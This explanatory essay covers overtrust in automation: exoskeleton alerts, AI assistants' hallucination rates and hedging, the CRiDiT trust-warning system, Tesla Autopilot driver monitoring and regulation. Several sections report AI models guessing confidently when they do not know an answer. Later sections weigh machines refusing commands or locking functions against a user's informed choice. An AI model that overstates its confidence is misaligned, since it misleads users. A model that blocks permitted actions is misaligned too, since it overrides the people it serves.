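The three trials the FDA reviewed before clearing the ReWalk in 2014 did not show whether wearers notice its alerts and respond correctly. They enrolled 7, 24 and 7 people, and mainly measured how far and how fast participants walked. Nobody fell, so the trials also could not show whether an alert prevents falls. Engineers did test whether the device detected a low battery, but a wearer can miss the alert even when the detector works perfectly.

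A later study came closer to testing how people use the device. Before the FDA cleared the ReWalk 6.0 for stairs, 11 users and 11 companions tried it on stairs and curbs and answered questions about safe use. The FDA reports that they completed 99% of the tasks with no difficulty the researchers could see. But the participants were using stairs as planned, and the reported results do not include how they responded to an unexpected vibration or a graceful collapse.

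For the ReWalk 7, Lifeward collected feedback from more than two dozen users and about as many therapists. Users liked the confidence and control the crutch buttons gave them. That is a good reason to keep the buttons, but confidence could also encourage a wearer to attempt more than the device can do.

The FDA's rules for exoskeletons require makers to test that safeguards work and to train people to use the devices. The rules do not specifically require makers to measure how many wearers notice an alert or how long they take to respond.

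Testing how patients respond to a rehabilitation robot's alerts would be practical. A therapist could secure the patient in an overhead harness, let her walk and talk as usual, and trigger each alert without telling her when. Researchers could record whether she noticed it, whether she knew what to do, how long she took and whether responding made her unsteady. Repeating the test after a few months at home would show whether she had forgotten the signal or stopped paying attention to it.

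Small studies would leave much doubt. If all 11 users in a test responded correctly, the true share of users who would fail could still be as high as 24%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than 5% would fail would require at least 59 users with no failures. Few makers could easily recruit that many people with spinal cord injuries for one device. Several makers could do so together if they agreed on a common set of signals, which would also spare users from learning new signals for each device.

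## How should an AI assistant make its own limits known?

When an exoskeleton fails, its wearer can often feel it stop or stumble. A wrong answer from an AI assistant reads as smoothly as a right one, so a user who doesn't know the subject may see nothing wrong. Any warning has to come from the assistant or its interface, such as a disclaimer, a hedge or a refusal to answer. A disclaimer on every answer seems to do little, but hedging some answers can help if those answers are wrong more often.

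### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

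In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at its medium setting) had the lowest rate, 4%.

A model can have a high guessing rate even when most of its answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly. Its guessing rate was therefore about 57%, because it gave wrong answers to about 12 of every 21 questions it did not answer correctly, but only about 13% of all the answers it gave were wrong.

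A model with a low guessing rate can still give a large share of wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%. If it knew the answers to only 10 questions in 100, it would guess wrongly on about 7 of the other 90, so roughly four in ten of its answers would be wrong. Users need to know how often the answers they receive are wrong, and they can't learn this from the guessing rate alone.

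Published rates also depend on who measures them and how. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, early versions of the announcement listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a version later that day listed 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for an older model fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time.

Models have improved a great deal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a guessing rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, while the rate for Gemini 4 Argon is now 4%. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced some of the questions. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops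 leaderboards* describes a model that knew more than its rivals but acknowledged ignorance less often.

### Disclaimers and reminders

The simplest warning is a fixed line near the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes. The line is the same for every answer, so it cannot help people identify the wrong ones, and at best it makes them more cautious about all answers.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To rely or not to rely?*, ran a randomised experiment in which 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer, others saw the model's most uncertain words highlighted, and others got advice that left them to work out the answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make reliance more appropriate overall, which suggests that people also rejected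 good advice.

A smaller study found no visible effect from a warning. In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), 15 people used a chatbot for legal, financial or hiring tasks. Whenever someone seemed to trust it too much, the screen displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." The person's estimated trust did not change on 21 of the 26 occasions when this warning appeared alone. It also did not change on 19 of the 29 occasions when trust was already about right and the system's rules called for no warning. The study had no control group and could have missed a small effect.

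People who see the same line every day may also stop reading it, as they do with other repeated warnings.

Some chatbots remind users that they are talking to a machine. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to do this at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Such reminders might limit emotional attachment, but they probably do little to stop people accepting wrong answers. Jones and colleagues found that people readily follow an AI even after recognising that it is one.

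### Doubt in the answer itself

An assistant can instead express doubt about a particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. They seemed to improve because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

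Because participants became more accurate overall, the hedges must have prevented more mistakes than they caused. Whether hedging does this depends on which answers the assistant hedges. For example, an assistant might give 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedge on 25 of the 100. Its user rejects every hedged answer and accepts the rest.

| | Hedges placed at random | Hedges that track errors |
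|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are right | 20 | 10 |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong answers the user still accepts | 15 | 5 |

If the assistant hedges at random, a user who rejects every hedged answer gives up 20 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones. If it hedges mostly on wrong answers, she gives up 10 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. If she looked up the hedged answers instead of rejecting them, she would check 25 answers in either case but find three times as many errors in the second.

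An assistant needs to show which of its answers are more likely to be wrong, as well as how often it is wrong overall. If it gets 80 of 100 answers right and says it is "80% sure" of each one, it is calibrated on average, but its user can't tell which 20 to doubt.

An assistant that expresses doubt can also seem more honest, and so more trustworthy. Ding and colleagues recorded two occasions when the chatbot explained its uncertainty, and the user's estimated trust rose both times. Two cases are weak evidence, and the added trust isn't a mistake if the chatbot's other answers are reliable. But a designer who adds hedges to make users more careful should check that the hedges don't make them less careful.

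### Confidence scores and second opinions

People may not use numerical confidence scores well, even though numbers are more exact than phrases. Gor and colleagues watched recordings of their trivia teams to learn why the teams changed their answers after seeing the AI's suggestions. The teams cited a confidence score in only 2.2% of these decisions, and those decisions were right just 52.3% of the time. When the teams relied on their own knowledge, they were right 92.4% of the time. Every team saw the scores, so the tournaments cannot show whether seeing them led people to accept fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones.

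The teams paid much more attention to whether their two AI teammates agreed, which they cited in 54.8% of decisions. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. Disagreement therefore signaled doubt, but it also made people reject good answers.

Agreement could also mislead the teams. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Two models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistake, so a second opinion from another AI is weaker evidence than one from an independent source.

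### Declining to answer

If an assistant declines to answer, its user cannot rely on a wrong answer from it. She also loses the answer if it would have been right. The stakes decide whether that is a good trade, much as they set the threshold for an alert. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the assistant should:

answer only if p > cost of a wrong answer / (cost of a wrong answer + benefit of a right answer)

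Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A measure that counts only right answers rewards guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. A wrong answer about a drug dose might do 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, in which case the assistant should decline unless it is at least 95% likely to be right.

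Whether an AI declines to answer matters most for people who have no answer of their own. When the teams studied by Gor and colleagues had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and it was right in 73.4% of those cases. Had the AIs declined at random, the teams would have lost nearly three right answers for every wrong one they avoided. To help the teams, the AIs would have had to decline mainly when they were wrong, and they were not especially good at judging this. In another part of the game, where players chose when to interrupt a question with an answer, the AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions and the humans in 20.0%. The low guessing rates of the Gemini 4 models suggest that newer models may judge better.

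A user may keep looking for an answer when an assistant declines to give one. She could ask a reference librarian or a different assistant that guesses.

### A system that warns when trust is too high

The chatbot that Ding and colleagues tested belongs to a more ambitious design. CRiDiT, short for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust, compares how much a user trusts the assistant with how much the assistant deserves it, and steps in when the two differ too much. Both estimates run from 0 to 1. Each session went as follows:

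1. The user fills in a questionnaire, which gives a starting estimate of trust. The assistant's trustworthiness starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test.
2. The user types a request. A hidden researcher may alter it to introduce a flaw, correct an earlier one or add an explanation, and records how good or bad the change is. The system then updates its estimate of trustworthiness.
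3. The user reads the reply, accepts or rejects it, and rates it. The system updates its estimate of trust.
4. The system subtracts trustworthiness from trust. If the gap exceeds a threshold of 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks or 0.08 for hiring, it warns the user to verify the output. If the gap is as large in the other direction, it tells the user that the system performs well and can be relied on.

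The system estimates trustworthiness by dividing its belief into three shares that add up to 1, for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". The score is the "trustworthy" share plus half the "undecided" share. The starting shares are 0.85, 0 and 0.15, which give a score of 0.925. When new evidence contradicts the old, a standard method would discard the conflict and rescale what is left, so strong evidence of a flaw could get lost among earlier successes. CRiDiT instead divides the conflict between "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". By its formulas, one flaw of the greatest severity lowers the starting score to about 0.73, compared with about 0.81 under the standard method.

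The table follows one participant without legal training through part of a session.

| Step | Event | Trust | Trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Researcher introduces a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | User's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Researcher introduces another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | User reacts to the flaw | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
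| 8 | Researcher corrects the assistant | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

This participant noticed the second flaw, but across all sessions, estimated trust stayed the same after most flaws (16 of 25), among experts and novices alike.

The gap looks largest at step 5 partly because the system lowers its estimate of trustworthiness before the user has seen the flawed reply. It therefore records overtrust that the user has had no chance to correct.

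Researchers tried correcting the assistant on six occasions of overtrust, and it narrowed the gap every time. It worked by improving the assistant rather than making users more careful, and users' trust rose on three of the six occasions. Additional explanations, tried on four occasions of overtrust, narrowed the gap only once. Fixing the fault is the better remedy when it is possible, but users still need warnings because an assistant cannot detect and fix all its own errors.

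### Can either quantity be measured?

CRiDiT depends on its two estimates, and both are unreliable. A general knowledge test is a poor measure of whether an assistant can assess a particular employment dispute. The starting score of 0.925 was higher than any participant's starting trust, so the system classified all 15 people as trusting it too little before they had talked to it. Under its rules, it would have begun by encouraging them to rely on it.

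During the session, the trustworthiness score reflected the hidden researcher's judgment of each change rather than measuring the reply's quality. Ding and colleagues chose the adjustment sizes to give plausible results in pilot sessions and did not validate them. If the researcher didn't record one of the assistant's mistakes, the score stayed the same, so a user who sensibly became warier could appear to trust the assistant too little.

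An automatic version would need another way to tell how good an answer is. It could run a check on arithmetic or computer code. For a question like whether a contract is fair, it might have to rely on the assistant's own confidence or a second model's opinion, with the weaknesses the trivia teams encountered.

Trust is also hard to measure. About 85% of the trust estimate came from whether the user accepted the reply. The system was therefore mostly measuring reliance, and someone in a hurry may accept a reply she doubts. Ding and colleagues point out that heart rate is no substitute because it can reflect stress instead of trust. The questionnaire also had a scoring error. Being more worried about privacy or more averse to risk raised a person's starting trust score when it should have lowered it.

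Even if the estimates improved, someone would still have to show that 0.7 on one scale means the same as 0.7 on the other. This problem affected the thresholds. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one for legal tasks, where they considered the risk highest, but legal sessions crossed their threshold least often, on 64.0% of steps compared with 82.2% for finance. Overall, 103 of the 144 steps (more than 70%) crossed a threshold, and people would soon learn to ignore a system that intervened that often.

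Ding and colleagues accept these limits and describe their system as a test bed. They want the next version to record why each estimate changed, so that researchers can tell whether the user or the assistant is responsible for a gap. They also suggest using tasks where people choose between options of known quality, and randomizing when and how the system intervenes. An experiment would need these changes to show whether such warnings work.

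### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values, which it sets out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them are relevant to overtrust. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and the other, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

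OpenAI addresses one commercial reason for encouraging dependence. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar aims. Under it, Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats dependence on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude for it is fine. A student who wants to become a programmer might not endorse that reliance.

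The models do not always follow these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). The guessing rates suggest the same about both companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released after the new Spec, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 guessed on more than half. These rates do not by themselves prove a breach of either company's rules, because the models may have said they were unsure when they gave wrong answers.

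The rules also leave hard cases open. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For example, a hurried user might ask for a one-word answer when the model is 70% sure. Adding a caveat would go against her instruction, giving only the answer would hide the model's doubt, and refusing would probably deny her a correct answer.

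### Is trust the wrong target?

Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who followed correct advice and still came to harm. They argue that researchers should stop treating the right level of trust as the general goal of AI assistance. Their first argument is that calibrating trust requires a known right answer. This limits calibration to what they call small-world problems, where someone could in principle list the options and the possible outcomes, and rules it out for large-world problems, where nobody can.

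Their second argument is that accepting advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. A person can also follow a rule, take a small step that is easy to reverse, or wait. Asking whether she trusts the assistant the right amount assumes that she has already decided to delegate the choice, and delegating it may itself be the mistake. The assistant may also change what she wants as they talk, which leaves no fixed standard for judging its advice.

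Benk and Sokol propose that assistants help people at three levels: choosing among options, choosing a way to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. In the hiker's case, the assistant would first have asked whether he needed to reach his destination that day, and then compared the paths.

One reply is to keep calibrated trust and improve its mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024) define good reliance by comparing a person's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled what the options are and how much each outcome is worth, which is the hard part of a large-world problem. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who never specify these things cannot conclude that their participants decided badly. Benk and Sokol object that this standard would exclude the decisions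 that matter most.

They concede that their own proposal is hard to evaluate. Without a correct answer, researchers have to judge a decision by how well the person made it, but few people would call the hiker's decision a success after his head injury, however carefully he had reasoned. It is also unclear how to test whether an assistant has helped to frame a problem well.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because many large questions contain small ones, and Benk and Sokol accept calibration for the small ones. Suppose a man with a spinal cord injury asks an assistant whether he should buy an exoskeleton. Whether a particular exoskeleton can climb stairs is a factual question, and the assistant should answer it with a level of confidence that matches its accuracy. Whether walking for an hour a day is worth the cost and the risk of a fracture depends on what he wants from his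 life. No confidence score could apply to that question, so the assistant would do better to say it cannot settle it and ask him what he hopes to do with the device.

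## When is a warning not enough?

A warning may not be enough when a mistake could seriously injure or kill someone, because people overlook warnings, misunderstand them or decide to take the risk. Engineers can instead remove the hazard or build a barrier against it. But users learn to get around some of these measures, and other measures stop people from doing things they have good reason to do.

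### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks safety measures by priority. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safe. If a risk remains, they should add protective measures, such as an automatic shut-off. Information for the user, which includes warnings, instructions and training, comes last. Manufacturers can use all three, but they shouldn't settle for a warning where a safer design is feasible.

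The table applies this order to an exoskeleton that cannot climb stairs safely.

| Priority | Possible measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe design | Leave out the stair function | The wearer can still fall down stairs she is walking past |
| 2. Protective measure | Detect the edge of a step and halt before it | The detector can miss a step, or halt where there is none |
| 3. Information | Put a warning on the frame and cover stairs in training | The wearer may forget the rule or break it |

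Information comes last because it works only when the user acts on it. Suppose a wearer comes to a staircase 200 times a year and obeys the warning 95% of the time. She would still step onto the stairs ten times. A barrier that worked 99% of the time would reduce that to two.

An alert from the machine falls somewhere between the last two levels. EU medical-device law counts alarms as protective measures and printed warnings as information. But a person has to respond to both, so an alarm shares many of a printed warning's weaknesses.

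### The Autopilot recall

The best evidence on stronger measures comes from cars with partial automation, which steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road. Many of these cars check whether the driver is paying attention.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Tesla's partial automation system, Autopilot, between 2021 and 2024. It found that the system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot let them do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse apparently played a part. These counts do not show how often Autopilot users crash compared with other drivers.

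In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to update their software. The update made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver. It also went beyond warnings. According to Tesla's description, quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention face "eventual suspension from Autosteer use", which means losing the part of Autopilot that steers.

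Four months later, the regulator began examining whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and concerns from the agency's first tests of updated cars. Owners had to turn on part of the update themselves, and drivers could easily turn it off again. That part was therefore a poor safeguard against deliberate misuse, because the drivers who most needed it were probably the least likely to keep it on.

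By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Yet Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter in which a member of Congress cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that seemed to show drivers asleep in Teslas. He asked whether the regulator had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera covered, or with drivers who wore hats or sunglasses to defeat it. Some people can probably evade the safeguards, but the videos don't show how many do.

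In March 2026 the regulator also escalated an investigation of Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, in 3.2 million cars. The system still requires an attentive driver, but the regulator is concerned that it may fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. If so, even an attentive driver might not know when to take over.

### Do reminders make drivers pay attention?

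In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers respond to Autopilot's reminders over time. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. At that time, Autopilot judged attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

If the car detected no force, it showed an icon and a flashing blue light. A driver who did not respond, usually within 15 seconds, heard one tone and then two. Finally the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

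| Week | Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also needed more initial reminders. In the seconds around these reminders, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. They took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped. In 3% of cases, they satisfied the sensor with a knee or another body part.

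The reminders therefore changed what drivers did without making them more attentive overall. The sensor was part of the problem, because about half of the first reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers learn from such reminders to nudge the wheel, whether or not they are watching the road.

Mueller and colleagues think the lockouts deterred misuse, because lockouts became rarer. The evidence is weak, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on, in two cases within two seconds. Slowing the car alone would probably not have changed their behaviour.

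*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) reports on a related study in which 29 people borrowed Volvos. The drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with partial automation than without it. The last group had a version with updated reminders, but they were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

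### When a camera watches the driver

Tracking a driver's eyes with a camera comes closer to measuring attention than sensing force on the steering wheel does. Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera this way so that drivers can take their hands off the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 that happened despite the camera. In both, a Ford hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

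In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each. These glances were too short for him to notice the stopped car, but each one restarted the countdown to the next alert.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter rule for its top ratings: the car must issue a warning once the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so he would probably have triggered this warning. It might not have saved anyone, though, because he had already received two alerts, the second eight seconds before the crash.

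In Philadelphia, the camera data showed the driver facing the windscreen. She was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the system classified a person looking at a phone there as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired and was driving at 72 miles an hour through a 45-mile-an-hour work zone.

Capping the speed might have done more than another alert, because a cap works even when the driver is looking at her phone. BlueCruise did not require drivers to use Ford's speed-limit system, and those who used it could set it to exceed the limit by 20 miles an hour. At 45 miles an hour, the car would have had about 40% of the kinetic energy it had at 72, and the NTSB found that the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the damage.

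Even so, better monitoring is spreading. The EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, and the NTSB wants US regulators to require monitoring that can detect repeated glances and phones in the driver's line of sight. According to Shepardson, the NTSB's chair said the two crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated BlueCruise.

Changing how the car shares control may also help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers whose usual system let them steer along with it were more willing to steer in difficult situations than drivers whose system switched off when they steered. The researchers asked about drivers' own systems, so people who like to stay involved may have chosen cars that allow it.

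### Making the user act or think

A forcing function is a design that makes the user act or think before the machine continues. For example, a microwave oven will not start with its door open. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that an exoskeleton could require its user to press a button every so often.

The Tesla study shows the weakness of this idea, because nudging a steering wheel is much like pressing a button. The head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warned that drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Pressing a button shows that the wearer is awake, but not that she has looked at the floor. She may also have to let go of a crutch to press it.

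Asking people to make a judgement may work better than asking them to press a button. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their study, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, and a simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

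These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, but they still followed some. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might reject the safer version. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs.

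Later experiments had mixed results. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina found that people who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation made better decisions but learned nothing about nutrition. People did learn when they saw only an explanation and had to reach the answer themselves. But when Bo, Wan and Anderson tested similar advice, it did not make people's reliance more appropriate overall.

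An exoskeleton could similarly display a question before the wearer stands up, such as "What surfaces will you cross today?", and then allow only the functions suitable for those surfaces. The question would make her think about the route while she is still seated, when a delay cannot make her fall. After a hundred sessions she might choose "level floor" without thinking, so a therapist could occasionally compare her answers with where she had walked. Nobody seems to have tested such a question on exoskeleton users.

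### Requiring another person

Borenstein and colleagues also propose designing a child's robot to work only when a caregiver is nearby or has given permission for the task. This would turn a common instruction, such as the Eve's requirement for a companion, into a protective measure.

A device could check for a companion by detecting a badge or phone, but that would show only that the badge or phone was in the room. A father could have left his phone on the sofa, or could be cooking with his back to his daughter. Making him hold down a button while she walks would be better evidence that he was there, but it would occupy a hand he might need to steady her.

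Requiring permission for each task is less demanding. A parent could allow walking in the living room for an hour and keep the stair function locked. But the parent must know what the exoskeleton can do, because a parent who overtrusts it would unlock the stair function. Many of the parents surveyed in 2017 expected their children to try running or climbing.

Borenstein and colleagues accept that home use is difficult to supervise. A clinic can require parents to stay in the room, but nobody can enforce this at home, and constant supervision could make the device too much trouble to use. If families could use it only in the clinic, children would lose much of its benefit.

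### Autonomy that grows with skill

Another approach is to give the user more freedom over time. In Borenstein and colleagues' version, a parent could choose to receive fewer notices once the robot seemed to be working reliably. Fewer notices mean less habituation, but long, faultless operation also makes people complacent, so the parent would get fewer notices just as they stopped checking.

It would be safer to base the change on what the user can do. Clinics already keep the necessary records. A therapist uses Lifeward's *ReWalk Basic Skills Inventory* to score the user on skills such as balancing, turning, passing through a doorway, stopping and doing a "graceful collapse". The user passes a skill by doing it independently or under supervision, and passes "with difficulty" if she needs some help but does at least 75% of the work. The companion gets full marks for understanding a skill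 without prompting. Both then sign a promise to use the ReWalk as they have learned.

The list of basic skills does not include stairs, and a signature cannot stop someone from trying them at home. An exoskeleton could store the therapist's scores and unlock each function only after the user and companion have passed the relevant test. It might unlock walking on level floors first, then slopes, then stairs.

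Skills can also fade. Someone who has been ill for three months may no longer be able to do what she could do when the therapist signed the form, so the system could lock the harder functions after a long gap until she repeats the test. Losing a function will feel worse than never having had it. A short test by video, with her companion beside her, might make this easier to accept than another trip to the clinic would.

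Cars could adapt in a similar way. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system could respond faster to drivers who had already ignored several reminders on the same trip. That would put little burden on attentive drivers, though a car with an inaccurate sensor might penalize them by mistake.

### Refusing a task

Borenstein and colleagues call refusing a command perhaps the most extreme remedy for overtrust. They cite Briggs and Scheutz (2015), who programmed a small humanoid robot to reject some commands. When a person told it to walk off the edge of a table, it declined because there was nothing ahead to stand on. It obeyed once the person promised to catch it. A machine can therefore refuse a command and still accept new information, but this robot could not check whether the promise was true.

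The wearer can ignore an alert but not a refusal. However, a false alarm does more harm when it stops her than when it only makes a sound, and this affects the choice of threshold. Of the two invented detectors from the discussion of false alarms, the sensitive one missed 5 dangerous steps and gave 999 false alarms over 100,000 steps, while the strict one missed 20 and gave 50.

Suppose a fall still does 500 units of harm, a needless refusal does five, and a correct refusal always prevents the fall. The first row of results below is based on these assumptions. The second is based on these and the further assumption that one needless refusal in a hundred makes the wearer fall.

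| Assumption | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals never cause falls | About 7,500 units | About 10,250 units |
| One needless refusal in 100 causes a fall | About 12,500 units | About 10,500 units |

The sensitive detector is better if refusing is safe, and the strict one is better if refusing sometimes causes a fall. An exoskeleton can therefore refuse readily while the wearer is sitting or standing still, but it should refuse much less readily once she is walking, when a sudden stop is dangerous.

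The calculation also leaves out how people react. The sensitive detector would refuse a safe step about once every hundred steps. Few people would tolerate that, and a wearer who stopped using the device would lose all its benefits.

### What the law requires

US rules depend heavily on training and information. FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) requires makers to provide a training programme. By the end of it, the clinician, the user and the companion must all be able to:

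- identify safe environments for the device
- use all its safety features
- operate it in real or simulated settings like those where it will be used

Labels must state the device's limitations and warn against activities and places that put the user at greater risk. Users also need a prescription.

The rule's listed measures against falls include device design, software checks, training and labels. Its listed measures against "use error" are only clinical testing, training and labels. Makers may still add a lock or a sensor to prevent users' mistakes, but the rule does not require them to. It also does not require an exoskeleton to detect stairs or check for a companion.

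Other US rules refer to ISO 14971 indirectly. Since February 2026, the FDA's general requirements for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard that refers makers to ISO 14971 for guidance on risk.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures, and finally through information and training. The EU AI Act sets a similar order for high-risk AI systems. An exoskeleton could count as a high-risk system if its AI performs a safety function and an outside body has to assess the device before sale.

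Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias), and disregard or override its output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. An exoskeleton's stop button would not meet this requirement if it froze the legs in mid-step.

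Awareness may be the weakest of these requirements. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so a maker could tell every user about it with little effect. The article sets no limit on how often people may follow wrong output.

The requirements for AI in products such as medical devices do not yet apply. Under the Act, they were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

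### The right to take risks

An adult without a disability can climb stairs when she is tired or carrying a heavy box, and she needs no one's permission. If an exoskeleton stops its wearer from doing the same, its maker is deciding where she may go. Disability advocates have long objected to this kind of protection. In 1972 the American writer Robert Perske argued for the "dignity of risk", meaning that people need to face ordinary risks to live a full life. The UN's 2006 convention on disability rights lists the freedom to make one's own choices among its principles.

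A wearer who overtrusts her exoskeleton and believes it will catch her has not chosen to risk a fall, because she doesn't think she is risking one. Correcting her belief respects her choice. But if she understands the danger and still wants to climb, locking the exoskeleton overrides her decision. A machine cannot easily tell these two cases apart, because people can know its limits and still expect it to work safely beyond them.

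Restrictions are easier to justify when other people could be hurt. All three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were in other vehicles, and both Ford drivers had only minor injuries. An exoskeleton wearer mostly endangers herself, though a companion who tries to catch her could also be injured.

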